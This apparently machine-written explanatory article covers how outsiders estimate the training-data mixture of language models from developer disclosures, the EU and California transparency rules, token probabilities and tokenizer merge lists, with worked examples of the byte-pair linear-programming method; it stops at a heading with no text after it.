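# Inferring the training data composition of language models whose corpora are undisclosed

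## What a training mixture is and what outsiders can observe

Developers train a large language model to predict text, using a very large collection of documents that are mostly web pages, with smaller amounts of code, books and academic papers. The training mixture is the share of that text that comes from each language, source or domain (a kind of text, such as web pages or code). The mixture has a large effect on what the model does well, but most developers don't disclose it. Outsiders have to infer it from the finished model, or from the parts of the model that the developer has made public. The survey *Data Mixing for Large Language Models Pretraining* (2026) treats this inference as the inverse of the usual research problem, in which the mixture is known and the aim is to find a better one.

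### Training stages, tokens and two measures

Developers train language models in stages. Olmo 3, a model family from the Allen Institute for AI, is a convenient example because its training data are public. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch et al., 2025) describes a pretraining stage of up to 5.9 trillion tokens (the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes) drawn from general text. Next come a mid-training stage of 100 billion tokens, heavy in mathematics, code and question answering, and a short stage on long documents. These stages produce a base model, which continues whatever text it receives. Post-training turns the base model into an assistant, using example answers, pairs of better and worse answers, and reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers.

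*Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) notes that "mid-training" has no standard definition and uses it for any phase between pretraining and post-training. Tu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on LLM Mid-Training*, define it more by purpose, as a stage that strengthens chosen skills while preserving general ones. A data type's share therefore has to be quoted for a specific training stage. For example, code makes up 6.9% of Olmo 3's pretraining text and about 20% of its mid-training text.

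A tokenizer is the program that cuts text into tokens. Most tokenizers use byte-pair encoding, which builds a vocabulary by repeatedly joining frequent pairs of tokens. The merge list records those joins in order. An unaccented Latin letter takes up one byte, and *The Life of a Token* (2026) gives a rough rule of four bytes per token for mainly English text. Olmo 3's web text averages about 4.5 bytes per token (36.5 trillion bytes to 8.14 trillion tokens).

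During training the developer adjusts the model to raise the probability it gives to each next token. As *A Statistical Framework for Training Data Auditing of Large Language Models* (2026) points out, those same probabilities are what audits of training data work from. Perplexity condenses them into one number for a text of N tokens:

$$\mathrm{PPL} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N}\log p(w_t \mid w_1,\dots,w_{t-1})\right)$$

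If a model gives every token in a text a probability of 1/20, the perplexity is 20, as though the model were picking among 20 equally likely tokens each time. Lower perplexity means better prediction. Text from the training data tends to have lower perplexity, but so does text that is easy to predict for other reasons, such as a standard copyright notice. Much of the difficulty in this field is distinguishing the two.

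Membership inference means deciding from a model's behaviour whether a given text was in its training data. Researchers usually grade it by AUC, the chance that a test scores a random training text above a random unseen one, so guessing gives 0.5. *OLMO-DETECT* (Shi, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) ran 18 of these tests on the OLMo 2 models, using closely matched training and unseen texts. The best average AUC was 0.68, meaning the test ranked about one pair in three in the wrong order.

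### Four meanings of "composition"

Someone who asks what share of a model's training data is code could be asking about four different quantities.

A source's share of the tokenizer's training text can differ from its share of the model's training data, because developers train the tokenizer separately and may use different text. Hayase, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Data Mixture Inference*, estimated from the merge list of Meta's first LLaMA model that books made up 23% of the tokenizer's text and web pages 11%. Meta had reported 4.5% books and 82% web pages for the model. Hayase and colleagues suspect that the tokenizer was trained on a different dataset from the model. Developers also reuse older tokenizers. The first OLMo model and the Pythia models took theirs from GPT-NeoX, so their merge lists are evidence about the text used in that older project.

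"Training mixture" can also refer to the collected corpus. Olmo 3's pool holds 9.31 trillion tokens, of which 137 billion, or 1.5%, are code. Even this figure depends on when one counts, since Ettinger and colleagues started with 252.6 billion web documents, had 38.8 billion left after filtering, and had 9.7 billion after removing duplicates.

The developer then samples text from the pool for training, repeating some of it. For Olmo 3, the sampled text contains 5.93 trillion tokens. Code makes up 409 billion of these, or about three passes over the available code on average. The sampled web text amounts to slightly more than half of the web pool, even though the best pages could appear up to seven times. "Training mixture" without qualification means the shares in this sampled text.

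The last mixture is the one that the finished model's behaviour reflects. In *LLMSurgeon*, Luo, Cui and colleagues (2026) distinguish it from the training mixture. If $p_i(x)$ is the distribution of text in domain $i$, the training text follows $\sum_i \alpha_i p_i(x)$, while the text the model generates follows $\sum_i \pi_i p_i(x)$. The weights $\alpha$ are the true training shares. The weights $\pi$, which Luo and colleagues call the effective prior, may differ from $\alpha$ because of how the model was trained or sampled. From text generated by Olmo 3, they estimated a code share of 12.4%, against a documented 7.1% in their reference version of the mixture. Part of that gap may be a real difference between $\pi$ and $\alpha$ and part may be estimation error, but the comparison cannot separate them.

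So 1.5%, 6.9% and 12.4% are all answers to the question about code in Olmo 3, and none of them contradicts the others.

### Units

Shares also depend on the unit they are measured in. Suppose a corpus holds 900 GB of English and 100 GB of Thai, and the tokenizer averages 4.5 bytes per token on English and 3 on Thai. A Thai character takes three bytes in the usual encoding, so a Thai token averages about one character.

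| Unit | English | Thai | Thai share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Characters | 900 billion | 33 billion | 3.6% |
| Bytes | 900 GB | 100 GB | 10% |
| Tokens in the corpus | 200 billion | 33 billion | 14% |
| Tokens in training, with two passes over the Thai | 200 billion | 67 billion | 25% |

In general, if language $i$ has $B_i$ bytes, $r_i$ bytes per token and $e_i$ passes in training, its share of the training tokens is

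$$s_i = \frac{e_i B_i / r_i}{\sum_j e_j B_j / r_j}$$

An outsider often knows neither $r_i$ nor $e_i$. The first changes whenever the developer changes the tokenizer. Willison (2026), in *Claude Token Counter, now with model comparisons*, quotes Anthropic's notice that the same input produces 1.0 to 1.35 times as many tokens in Claude Opus 4.7 as before, depending on the type of content. If the Thai text in the example produced 1.35 times as many tokens and the rest produced the same number as before, a single pass over the same corpus would be 18% Thai instead of 14%.

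A source's share also changes if documents are counted. Academic PDFs are 1% of the documents in Olmo 3's pool but 10% of its tokens, because papers are long. Estimation methods use different units too. Hayase and colleagues measure shares in bytes. Takase and Honda (2026), in *Toward LLMs Beyond English-Centric Development*, have a model generate 100,000 sequences of 1,000 tokens and count the sequences in each language. Two estimates for the same model can therefore differ even if both are correct, and anyone comparing them has to convert them to the same unit first.

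### Levels of access

What an outsider can estimate depends on how much access the developer gives them. Papers classify this access as black-box, grey-box or white-box, but they use the terms inconsistently. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) defines black-box access as sending queries and observing outputs, and calls it typical of most third-party evaluations. *Diff Mining* (2026) classifies access to token probabilities as grey-box and reserves white-box for full access to a model's internals. Yet *A Statistical Framework for Training Data Auditing of Large Language Models* uses "black-box" even though its auditor gets the probability of every token. It is safer to state exactly what the auditor can access.

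| What the outsider has | Procedures it allows | What the result describes |
|---|---|---|
| Documents only | Collecting the developer's own statements | The collected corpus or the sampled text, often without saying which |
| Public tokenizer | Solving for shares from the merge list; testing whether a dataset was in the tokenizer's text | The tokenizer's training text |
| Text output | Classifying generated text; checking whether the model completes particular documents or test questions | The effective mixture; for completions, whether particular text was in the sampled text |
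| Token probabilities | Comparing perplexity across domains; most membership inference | The sampled text, blurred by how predictable each text is |
| Weights | Everything that text output and probabilities allow; comparing a base model with its fine-tuned version | As above, plus the mixture used in fine-tuning |

Developers of closed models have often published their tokenizers so that customters can estimate costs. Besides the shares of a training mixture, a tokenizer can give evidence about single datasets. *Membership Inference Attacks on Tokenizers of Large Language Models* (2025) reports an AUC of 0.771 on a tokenizer with 200,000 tokens. Anthropic published the tokenizer of its early Claude models but not the one for Claude 3. *ctok*, an unofficial program, reconstructs the newer Claude token counts from measurements and has recovered thousands of vocabulary pieces. It does not recover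 the order in which the tokenizer learned them, which the merge-list method requires.

Text output is available for nearly every model, though not always in the form a method requires. Takase and Honda start generation from an empty prompt, which suits a base model. *Uncovering the Tells* (2026), a test for benchmark questions in training data, works only if the user can write the opening words of the model's reply, which some providers no longer allow on newer models. *Black-Box Membership Inference via Word-Level Probability Estimation* (2026) needs only ordinary continuations and also covers commercial models.

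Token probabilities are less often available. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) found that 23% of the reachable endpoints on OpenRouter, a gateway to several hundred models, returned them on request. Even these may not be enough to compute a document's perplexity, which requires the probability of each token in the document. *Auditing Provenance Sensitivity in LLM Agent Action Selection* (2026) notes that some closed services give probabilities only for the tokens the model generates. *Extending Minimal Pairs with Ordinal Surprisal Curves and Entropy Across Applied Domains* (2026) suggests that repeated sampling can approximate the missing probabilities, though this takes many more queries.

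Access to the weights removes these obstacles, since anyone who can run the model can score any text. It is less clear how much the weights directly reveal about the mixture. *WARP* (Huang, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) takes a base model and its fine-tuned version, constructs intermediate models between them, and measures how strongly sample text from each domain would push the model along that path. The average error in the estimated share of each domain was as low as 0.046 on BERT and 0.104 on GPT-2, compared with 0.154 for guessing equal shares, which is a large improvement on BERT and a modest one on GPT-2. Both are small models from before 2020, and the result covers only fine-tuning data, not the pretraining mixture.

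### Open-corpus models as the check

To test a method for estimating unknown mixtures, researchers need models whose mixtures are known. They can train small models on mixtures they choose, as Huang and colleagues did, but they can rarely afford to do so at realistic scale. For tests at that scale, they depend on open-corpus models, whose developers publish the training data.

Few such models are open at every stage of training. Shi and colleagues count only OLMo 2 and OLMo 3 as open at all three. The Swiss Apertus models arguably qualify too, since *Apertus* (2025) describes releasing intermediate checkpoints and scripts that reproduce the training data. Apertus is especially useful for testing estimates of language shares because its pretraining text spans 1,811 languages, while the Olmo 3 pipeline keeps only English web pages. However, the Apertus training objective is designed to suppress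 word-for-word recall, so a test that relies on recall may fail on Apertus but work on other models. *Apertus 1.5* (2026) presents a successor that adds images and audio to the training data, so its token shares are no longer shares of text alone.

A good score on an open-corpus model can overstate how well a method works. Takase and Honda checked their language estimates against the shares published for Meta's Llama 2 and found rank correlations of 0.77 and 0.80 for two sizes of the base model. Rank correlation compares only the order of the languages, so estimates of 60% and 90% English would score the same if the order didn't change. Luo and colleagues use a stricter measure, overlap accuracy, which is one minus half the summed absolute differences between true and estimated shares. They reach 89% on OLMo 2. But 95.5% of OLMo 2's text in their reference is web text, so guessing "all web"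 without looking at the model would score 95.5%. On the first OLMo, which is 81% web text, the same guess would score 13 points lower than their method.

Estimates for frontier models, the most capable ones, are also doubtful because outsiders can usually access these models only after post-training. Takase and Honda's correlations fell to 0.62 and 0.60 on the fine-tuned versions of Llama 2, so they restricted their estimates to base models. Luo and colleagues give a similar warning about their own method. Researchers can measure this problem with OLMo and Apertus, which come with checkpoints after each stage of post-training. *Represented but misread* (2026) used these checkpoints to follow a different change step by step, and researchers could run any mixture estimate on the same sequence to see at which stage it becomes inaccurate.

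Synthetic data, meaning text that other models wrote, can make a mixture's categories harder to define and their shares harder to estimate. By the labels in Ettinger and colleagues' own breakdown, about 58% of Olmo 3's mid-training text is synthetic. It includes flashcards that a model made from Reddit posts, comprehension questions made from Wikipedia, and reasoning traces from Google's Gemini. It is not obvious how a classifier with categories for web, books and Wikipedia should label the comprehension questions. Olmo 3's mid-training follows a pretraining stage some sixty times larger, which consists mainly of text collected from the web and other existing sources. A frontier developer may have used far more synthetic text, and used it earlier in training.

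*Uncovering the Tells* warns that the signal may also weaken as models improve, because their predictions come closer to the real text whether or not they trained on it. The open-corpus models in these checks are mostly small. The largest in Luo and colleagues' set has 65 billion parameters, and outside the OLMo family, Shi and colleagues confirmed their findings on models with at most 7 billion.

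## Collecting what developers disclose

The easiest way to estimate a training mixture is to use what the developer has already published. Few developers publish the whole mixture, but many publish some details, such as its total size, a list of broad categories, or a statement that they used no customer data. Even a vague statement narrows the possible mixtures and gives outsiders something to check later estimates against. If a developer reports 17% code and a tokenizer analysis estimates 2%, the discrepancy needs explaining.

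### Where to look

It makes sense to start with the documents most likely to contain a number and to finish with those that mostly contain yes-or-no answers.

| Place to look, in order | What it can yield |
|---|---|
| Technical report (the long paper published with a release) | A number, if the developer gives shares; otherwise often just the total size |
| Model card (the short description published beside the model) | Sometimes a number missing from the report, or a statement that the data are the same as for an earlier model; often nothing |
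| EU public summary | A bound on total size, a cut-off date, a yes or no for each type of source, and sometimes the names of datasets |
| California documentation | A yes or no on licensed, personal and synthetic data; a rough count of data points |
| Transparency index reports | A yes or no on whether a disclosure meets a fixed standard, and a pointer to where it is |

For closed models, the EU and California documents matter most because developers rarely disclose data proportions anywhere else. Whoever does the search should copy the exact wording and note the model version, training stage and unit it refers to, since a figure like "8% multilingual" is hard to use later without those details.

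### An audit of 41 releases

*What Carries Forward?* (Islam and Zaman, 2026) reports an audit, completed in October 2026, of how often the first two rows of the table yield a number. The audit covers 41 model entries from 17 families, where an entry is a single release or a group of variants that the developer documented together. Of the 41 entries, 27 are open-weight, meaning that anyone can download the model but not its training data, and 14 are open-source, meaning that the data and code are largely available too.

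Islam and Zaman took their checklist from the Foundation Model Transparency Index, a scoring scheme from Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models. The index grades developers on what they disclose, from data to downstream use. Disclosure improved in the 2024 edition and declined again in the 2025 edition. They applied 24 of the 2025 indicators to individual releases, counting only information about pretraining. Seven of the 24 cover how the developer acquired the data, three how it processed them, and five the properties of the data, including size, languages and domains. Another four cover computing power and three cover training methods. The last two cover parent models and the overlap between the training data and the tests used to evaluate the model. An entry scores 1 or 0 on each indicator.

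The average score was 8.9 out of 24. The lowest open-source entry scored 14 and the highest open-weight entry scored 10, a gap that is partly built in, because some indicators reward exactly the openness that defines the groups. The indicators closest to the training mixture look much worse than the averages:

| Indicator | Open-weight entries meeting it (of 27) | Open-source entries meeting it (of 14) |
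|---|---|---|
| Total data size | 23 | 14 |
| Acquisition methods | 5 | 14 |
| Five largest public datasets | 1 | 8 |
| Language composition | 2 | 0 |
| Domain composition | 0 | 3 |
| Train–test overlap | 0 | 0 |

Only two entries, Llama 2 and the original Falcon models, met the language criterion. OLMo 3 and two versions of K2, another open-source family, were the only three to meet the domain criterion. So developers who state the total size, as 37 of the 41 did, usually don't say what the data consists of.

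No open-source entry met the language criterion, even though anyone can download the data and count, because Islam and Zaman scored what developers state, not what others could work out from the corpus. This is a mild inconvenience for an outsider who only wants the number, who has to run a language classifier over the corpus instead of reading a table.

ChatGPT extracted the audit's evidence and proposed scores, and both authors then checked every score. The second checker worked from the first's records, so there is no independent measure of the scores' reliability. Nearly every entry needed a technical report, which probably favours well-documented models. The sample contains no closed models, so it cannot show how much the developers of GPT, Claude or Gemini disclose.

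### Why a zero does not mean silence

A zero in the audit means that the evidence fell short of the criterion, but the developer may still have disclosed something. Someone who skips every entry with a zero will miss some of the best numbers available.

Meta published the shares of all seven of Llama 1's sources, but the audit gives the model a zero for domain composition and credits the shares under public datasets instead. Llama 3.1 also gets a zero for domain composition. Meta reported a mixture of 50% general knowledge, 25% mathematics and reasoning, 17% code and 8% multilingual text, but Islam and Zaman judged those four categories too broad. Llama 3.1 gets another zero for train–test overlap. Meta described a method for finding test questions in the training data by matching runs of eight tokens, and gave results for important benchmarks, but the criterion requires a figure for every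 capability test that the developer reports.

The language criterion requires a developer to list every language that makes up at least 1% of the data, give each proportion to two significant figures, and say how it identified the languages. The proportions are of documents, not tokens, so even a disclosure that earns full credit may need converting.

A score of 1 can mislead in the other direction. All 14 open-source entries got credit for disclosing their use of data from the developer's own products and services. A developer can earn that point by stating that it used no such data, so the score doesn't show that all 14 trained on customer conversations. A statement of non-use still helps in inferring the mixture, because it sets one component to zero.

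### Llama, and the danger of carrying figures forward

Developers don't reliably repeat or extend what they disclosed before. Islam and Zaman compared 24 pairs of neighbouring releases within model families and found that the disclosure score fell in 11 pairs, rose in six and stayed the same in seven. Some of the falls may be because older models have had longer to accumulate documentation.

Meta's Llama family shows how the losses happen. With Llama 2, Meta replaced the named sources of Llama 1 with the phrase "a new mix of publicly available sources", but it added a breakdown by language. With Llama 3.1, it explained its data processing much more fully and gave the four categories above, but it dropped the language breakdown and did not restore the named sources. Although the total score partly recovered, going from 10 to 6 to 8, the three reports describe the mixture in different ways,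 so no two of them can be compared to show how any share changed.

Filling gaps in a developer's latest report with figures from an earlier one can lead to large errors. For example, GitHub supplied 4.5% of Llama 1's training data, whereas code made up 17% of Llama 3.1's, nearly four times the share. The two categories don't match exactly, but differences in definition are unlikely to explain a gap that size.

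Islam and Zaman applied an earlier disclosure to a later model only if the developer explicitly stated that the data or procedure was unchanged, and a shared model family name wasn't enough. This is a sensible rule that outsiders can copy. Without such a statement, the earlier figure can still suggest what to look for, but it shouldn't go in the later model's row of a dataset.

### The EU public summary

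Since 2025, the EU has required training data disclosures for closed models as well. Article 53(1)(d) of its AI Act obliges every provider of a general-purpose AI model on the EU market, including free and open-source models, to publish a summary of the model's training content. Providers must use the form in the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content*, published on 24 July 2025.

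According to the European Commission's FAQ, the form has three parts. The first identifies the provider and the model and gives the types of content (text, images, audio, video), the size of each "within broad ranges", and general characteristics of the data. The second lists the provider's sources under set headings: public datasets, private datasets, text scraped from the web, user data and synthetic data. The third covers how the data is processed, such as measures to respect copyright and remove illegal content.

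Even a provider that fills in the form completely would not reveal its training mixture. In describing the form, the Commission mentions no percentage for any language, domain or source. A provider must name all large public datasets and, for scraped text, its crawlers, the period of collection and the top 10% of all the domains it scraped. Small and medium-sized companies can list the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer. Such a list could settle whether a particular large website was in the data far more firmly than the membership tests described earlier. The Commission deliberately asked for less detail where it thought trade secrets were at stake.

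The obligation has applied since 2 August 2025, and a new model's summary is due by the day the model goes on the market. Providers of older models have until 2 August 2027. The Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce the rule since 2 August 2026, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

If a provider fine-tunes a model that is already on the market, the summary for the new version need only cover the added data and refer to the original model's summary. An outsider therefore has to consult both, but if the original came out before August 2025, its summary may not be available until August 2027.

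### What providers have filed

No official register of the summaries exists, so researchers have had to search for them on providers' websites. The AI Accountability Lab, a research group at Trinity College Dublin, does this and grades the summaries it finds, using the method set out in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026). By early December 2026, the lab's *GPAI Training Transparency* listed 80 summaries, 64 of which the group had graded. It also listed 46 models that appeared to need a summary but for which the group could find none, including GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.7 Flash.

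These numbers change quickly. On 7 August, days after enforcement began, the group had found 39 summaries, and MiniMax was the only Chinese developer that had filed one. DeepSeek, Tencent and ByteDance have since filed too. The list of missing summaries is also a preliminary judgement. For example, OpenAI filed a summary for GPT-5.6 Luna, and if Sol is a version of Luna, it may not need its own.

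Each summary gets one grade for transparency and one for usefulness, from A+ down to F:

| Provider | Summaries graded | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 6 | C+ | D+ |
| Anthropic | 8 | C, with one C+ | D+ |
| Google | 2 | C+ | C |
| DeepSeek | 1 | D+ | D+ |
| Swiss AI Initiative (Apertus) | 2 | A and B+ | A+ |

The best grades go mostly to small European developers, several of which build openly documented models. This limits the summaries' value for mixture research, because the fullest ones tend to describe models that are already well documented. A high grade also does not mean that a summary gives the proportions of the training data. The group grades largely with copyright holders in mind, and Apertus, which received an A and an A+, scored zero for both language and domain composition in Islam and Zaman's audit.

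An outsider can extract three kinds of information from a leading company's summary: a size range for each type of content, the latest date of data collection, and a yes or no for each category of source. These are the fields in *EU AI Act*, an online dataset that gathers the filed summaries into comparable rows. The AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) describes problems with many of the answers in these summaries.

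Anthropic publishes a separate summary for each model, which allows comparisons within a family. But it uses phrases such as "some data was collected up to" a given date. Read strictly, this means that collection continued at least until then, and other data may have been collected later. Google has used a single document for a whole family of models, even when it trained them in significantly different ways, so a "yes" to synthetic data might apply to every model in the family or to only one. OpenAI publishes its summaries on a general help page about the AI Act, so a search of its model documentation alone would miss them.

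Two omissions are a bigger problem than the wording. Most providers name Common Crawl, a periodically updated public archive of web pages, without stating which versions they used. And as of August, no provider had listed the websites it crawled, although the form calls for them. Forty-one more summaries have turned up since, so this may have changed and is worth rechecking.

### California's AB 2013

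A California law, AB 2013, has required developers of generative AI since 1 January 2026 to post a "high-level summary" of their training data on their websites. It covers systems released since the start of 2022. Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*, counts 12 required topics. They include the sources or owners of the datasets, the number of data points, the dates of collection, and whether the data contain licensed, copyrighted, personal or synthetic material. Developers may give ranges or estimates for the number of data points in datasets that keep changing. The law sets no penalties, so the state would probably enforce it through its general unfair competition law.

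Collecting disclosures has yielded little so far. OpenAI describes the training data for its systems together, under headings such as public material, data from partnerships, information from users and human trainers, and synthetic data. It adds that it began collecting data around 2018, but does not link any of these details to a particular model.

Even this much is in dispute, because xAI, the developer of the Grok models, sued California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, in December 2025. (The company is now SpaceXAI, according to Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws*.) In early March 2026 a federal judge refused to suspend the law during the case. xAI appealed, and the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, heard the appeal on 18 November but had not ruled by 28 November. Developers must keep publishing in the meantime. The appeal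 concerns only whether xAI should get temporary relief, and the constitutional questions remain open.

xAI's main complaint is about trade secrets. Its training datasets, it argued in the lawsuit, are "valuable precisely because they are not public", as Bloomberg Law's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025) quotes it. On this view, forcing xAI to reveal them amounts to taking its property without compensation. On appeal it added that even a partial list of sources could show rivals what to collect. The argument isn't silly, since a mixture that makes for a better model is worth money. The law also reaches back to models that developers built before it existed, and Sokhansanj (2026), in *xAI’s Challenge to California’s AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*, thinks this could help xAI, since a claim of this kind depends on whether the owner could reasonably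 have expected to keep the information confidential. xAI also argues that the law is too vague and that it compels speech in violation of the First Amendment.

California replies that it wants only general descriptions and that xAI has not identified a single secret it would have to publish. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) quotes the judge, who similarly criticised xAI's "generalizations and hypotheticals" in March. As Sokhansanj points out, OpenAI and Anthropic posted their summaries without apparent difficulty, which makes it harder for xAI to argue that compliance destroys anything of value. The Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP), an advocacy group that supports the law, also objects in *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)* that much of the material xAI wants to treat as its own secret is other people's writing and personal data.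 That is a good argument against keeping the sources secret, but a weaker one against keeping their proportions secret, because the proportions are xAI's own work.

On the speech claim, MLex's *California AG defends data disclosure law before US appellate court* (2026) quotes Bonta's argument that facts which help consumers choose between models are "classic commercial speech", which the state has more freedom to regulate. Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) presents a supporting brief with a similar argument.

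California's best argument is that the summaries are too general to reveal a secret. If so, they are also too general to reveal a training mixture, and a victory for the state would do little for mixture estimation. At the hearing, Danielle Forrest, one of the judges, asked the state's lawyer where the power to demand information ends. The answer may matter more to researchers than who wins, because the statute doesn't define how detailed a "high-level summary" must be.

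### Turning a vague statement into an interval

When a developer does publish shares, the categories are seldom the ones that a researcher needs. They can still give a range. Let $c_k$ be the published share of category $k$, and suppose that between a fraction $a_k$ and a fraction $b_k$ of that category is the kind of text in question. The share $s$ of that text in the whole mixture then satisfies

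$$\sum_k a_k c_k \;\le\; s \;\le\; \sum_k b_k c_k$$

The share of non-English text in Llama 3.1's training data is an example. The shares in the second column come from Meta. The fractions in the next two columns are guesses, chosen for illustration.

| Category | Published share | Non-English, low guess | Non-English, high guess | Contribution to the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 50% | 0 | 0.10 | 0 to 5 points |
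| Mathematics and reasoning | 25% | 0 | 0.10 | 0 to 2.5 points |
| Code | 17% | 0 | 0.05 | 0 to 0.9 points |
| Multilingual | 8% | 0.90 | 1 | 7.2 to 8 points |
| **Total** | **100%** | | | **7.2 to 16.4 points** |

If the guesses are right, the non-English share is between 7% and 16%. Rounding in the published shares could widen this range by about half a point at either end.

More than half of the interval's width comes from the guess that up to a tenth of the general-knowledge text might not be in English, so further reading would be most useful there. Meta also described a step that identifies which of 176 languages a document is in. If it used that step to move all non-English documents into the multilingual category, the high guesses for the other three categories drop to about zero and the interval shrinks to between 7% and 8%. A researcher who isn't sure whether Meta did this should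 keep the wide interval and record the assumption beside it. Replacing the interval with its midpoint, 12%, would hide how uncertain the estimate is.

The same four numbers are nearly useless for other questions. Estimating the share of web pages, for example, would require guessing how much of the general-knowledge and mathematics text came from the web. That could be most of it or not much, so the interval would cover most of the range from 0 to 100%.

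Size ranges in the EU summaries allow a similar calculation for a named dataset. If a public dataset contains $D$ tokens, the provider used all of it once, and the total lies between $L$ and $U$ tokens, then the dataset's share is between $D/U$ and $D/L$. For example, a dataset of 1 trillion tokens and a hypothetical total of 5 to 20 trillion give a share between 5% and 20%. If the range has no upper end, the calculation gives only an upper bound on the share. The provider may have filtered the dataset first, which lowers the share, or repeated it during training, which raises it. If the provider names Common Crawl without giving a version, $D$ is unknown and the share cannot be calculated this way.

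## Estimating language and domain shares from a tokenizer's merge list

Some developers don't disclose the composition of their training data but do publish the tokenizer, and the order of its merges depends on the text it was trained on. Hayase and colleagues developed a method for estimating the share of each language and domain in that text from the merge order. On tokenizers they had trained themselves, the typical error for languages was about 0.02 percentage points. The error is probably much larger for commercial tokenizers. The estimates also describe the tokenizer's training text, which can be very different from the model's.

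### How byte-pair encoding works

The training program first splits the text into words or similar short pieces, a step called pretokenization. No token can extend across two pieces. The program then breaks each piece into bytes, which are the first tokens, and repeats these steps:

1. It counts how often each pair of neighbouring tokens occurs in the text.
2. It adds the most frequent pair to the merge list.
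3. It replaces that pair with a single new token wherever the pair occurs.

It stops when the vocabulary reaches the size the developer chose, often 100,000 tokens or more.

Suppose a tiny text contains "the" five times, "in" four times and "this" three times. The letters "t" and "h" occur together eight times, more than any other pair, so "th" is the first merge. Every "h" is now part of a "th" token, so the five occurrences of "h" followed by "e" have become "th" followed by "e". This is now the most common pair, which makes "the" the second merge. The third is "in", which occurs four times. To tokenize new text, the program applies the same merges in the same order, so "then" becomes "the" and "n".

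This merge list alone shows that "t" and "h" were at least as frequent as any other pair in the original text, that "th" and "e" were at least as frequent as any other pair after the first merge, and so on down the list. Some of the evidence is visible without calculation. GPT-4o's tokenizer joins a semicolon to a line break at merge 52, which would be odd if its training text contained little code. The word "self", which Python programs use constantly, is among the first 50 merges of the early Claude tokenizer.

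### From merges to shares

Imagine that a developer trained a tokenizer only on English prose and Python code, with English making up a share $a$ of the bytes. An outsider can't see that text but can count pairs in other English and Python text. Say the counts per kilobyte are as follows (the numbers are invented, and two spaces are already one token, so that four spaces form a pair):

| Pair | English | Python | Mixture |
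|---|---|---|---|
| "th" | 30 | 6 | $6 + 24a$ |
| Four spaces | 2 | 40 | $40 - 38a$ |
| "in" | 24 | 5 | $5 + 19a$ |

If "th" merges first, it must have been at least as frequent in the mixture as four spaces:

$$6 + 24a \ge 40 - 38a \quad\Rightarrow\quad a \ge \tfrac{34}{62} \approx 0.548$$

Comparing "th" with "in" adds nothing, because "th" is more frequent in both kinds of text. If four spaces merge next, ahead of "in", then

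$$40 - 38a \ge 5 + 19a \quad\Rightarrow\quad a \le \tfrac{35}{57} \approx 0.614$$

So two merges are enough to put the English share between 55% and 61%. If four spaces had merged before "th", the share would have been at most 55%.

The same reasoning works for any number of categories. Let $\alpha_i$ be the share of category $i$, and let $c_{i,p}^{(t)}$ be how often the pair $p$ occurs per byte of reference text from that category, after the first $t-1$ merges. If $m^{(t)}$ is the pair that the tokenizer merged at step $t$, then for every other pair $p$

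$$\sum_i \alpha_i\, c_{i,m^{(t)}}^{(t)} \;\ge\; \sum_i \alpha_i\, c_{i,p}^{(t)}$$

The shares must also be non-negative and add up to 1. All of these conditions are linear in the shares, so standard linear programming software, which minimises a linear quantity under linear constraints, can find the shares that satisfy them.

In practice the inequalities usually contradict each other, because the outsider and the developer count pairs in different text. Suppose "in" merges third in the example and "er" merges fourth, ahead of "se". If "er" occurs 20 times per kilobyte in English and 3 times in Python, and "se" occurs 8 times in English and 24 times in Python, then $a$ must be at least 0.636. But the upper limit is 0.614, so no value of $a$ fits.

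Hayase and colleagues deal with this by adding slack variables, non-negative amounts by which an inequality may fail:

$$v^{(t)} + v_p + \sum_i \alpha_i\, c_{i,m^{(t)}}^{(t)} \;\ge\; \sum_i \alpha_i\, c_{i,p}^{(t)}$$

The program then finds the shares and slack values that minimise the total slack, $\sum_t v^{(t)} + \sum_p v_p$. In the example, the solution is $a = 0.614$, which leaves "er" 0.7 occurrences per kilobyte short of "se". Raising $a$ further would violate the inequality for four spaces by more than it would reduce the shortfall for "er".

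There are two kinds of slack because the texts can differ in two ways. If a string was unusually common in the developer's text, it merged surprisingly early, and a single $v^{(t)}$ relaxes the constraints between that merge and all its competitors. If a string is unusually common in the reference text, such as a cookie notice that appears on thousands of web pages, it will appear more common than the string actually merged at step after step, and a single $v_p$ relaxes the constraints for all of those steps.

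### Solving a program with billions of constraints

Every merge competes with every other possible pair, so the number of constraints grows with the cube of the vocabulary size. Using only the first part of the merge list helps, but tens of billions of constraints can remain. Most of them don't matter, since a pair that hardly ever occurs was never going to merge first. Hayase and colleagues therefore add constraints only when they turn out to be needed:

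1. Start by guessing that all shares are equal and all slack is zero.
2. Go through the merges and find the inequalities that this guess violates.
3. Solve a small program that contains only those inequalities.
4. Check the new solution against the full merge list, add any further inequalities that it violates, and solve again.

When the solution to the smaller program violates none of the full program's constraints, it is also optimal for the full program, because leaving constraints out cannot increase the minimum slack.

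Checking is fast because each merge changes only the counts of pairs next to it, usually a few hundred at most. The software stores these changes instead of a full set of counts for each step, and can check 30,000 merges in less than ten seconds. On ordinary processors, a full solution took a few minutes for the easier test tokenizers and up to a day for commercial ones.

The merge list may need cleaning first. For example, Llama 3's list contains three ways to build the token " the", because converting the tokenizer between formats added merges that training never produced. Only one of the three can ever apply, so the others must be removed. The first 1,395 merges in Gemma's list are runs of line breaks, tabs and spaces that Google seems to have inserted by hand. An outsider also has to reconstruct the pretokenization rules, which is fairly easy to do by looking at which characters occur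 together in tokens.

### Accuracy on known mixtures

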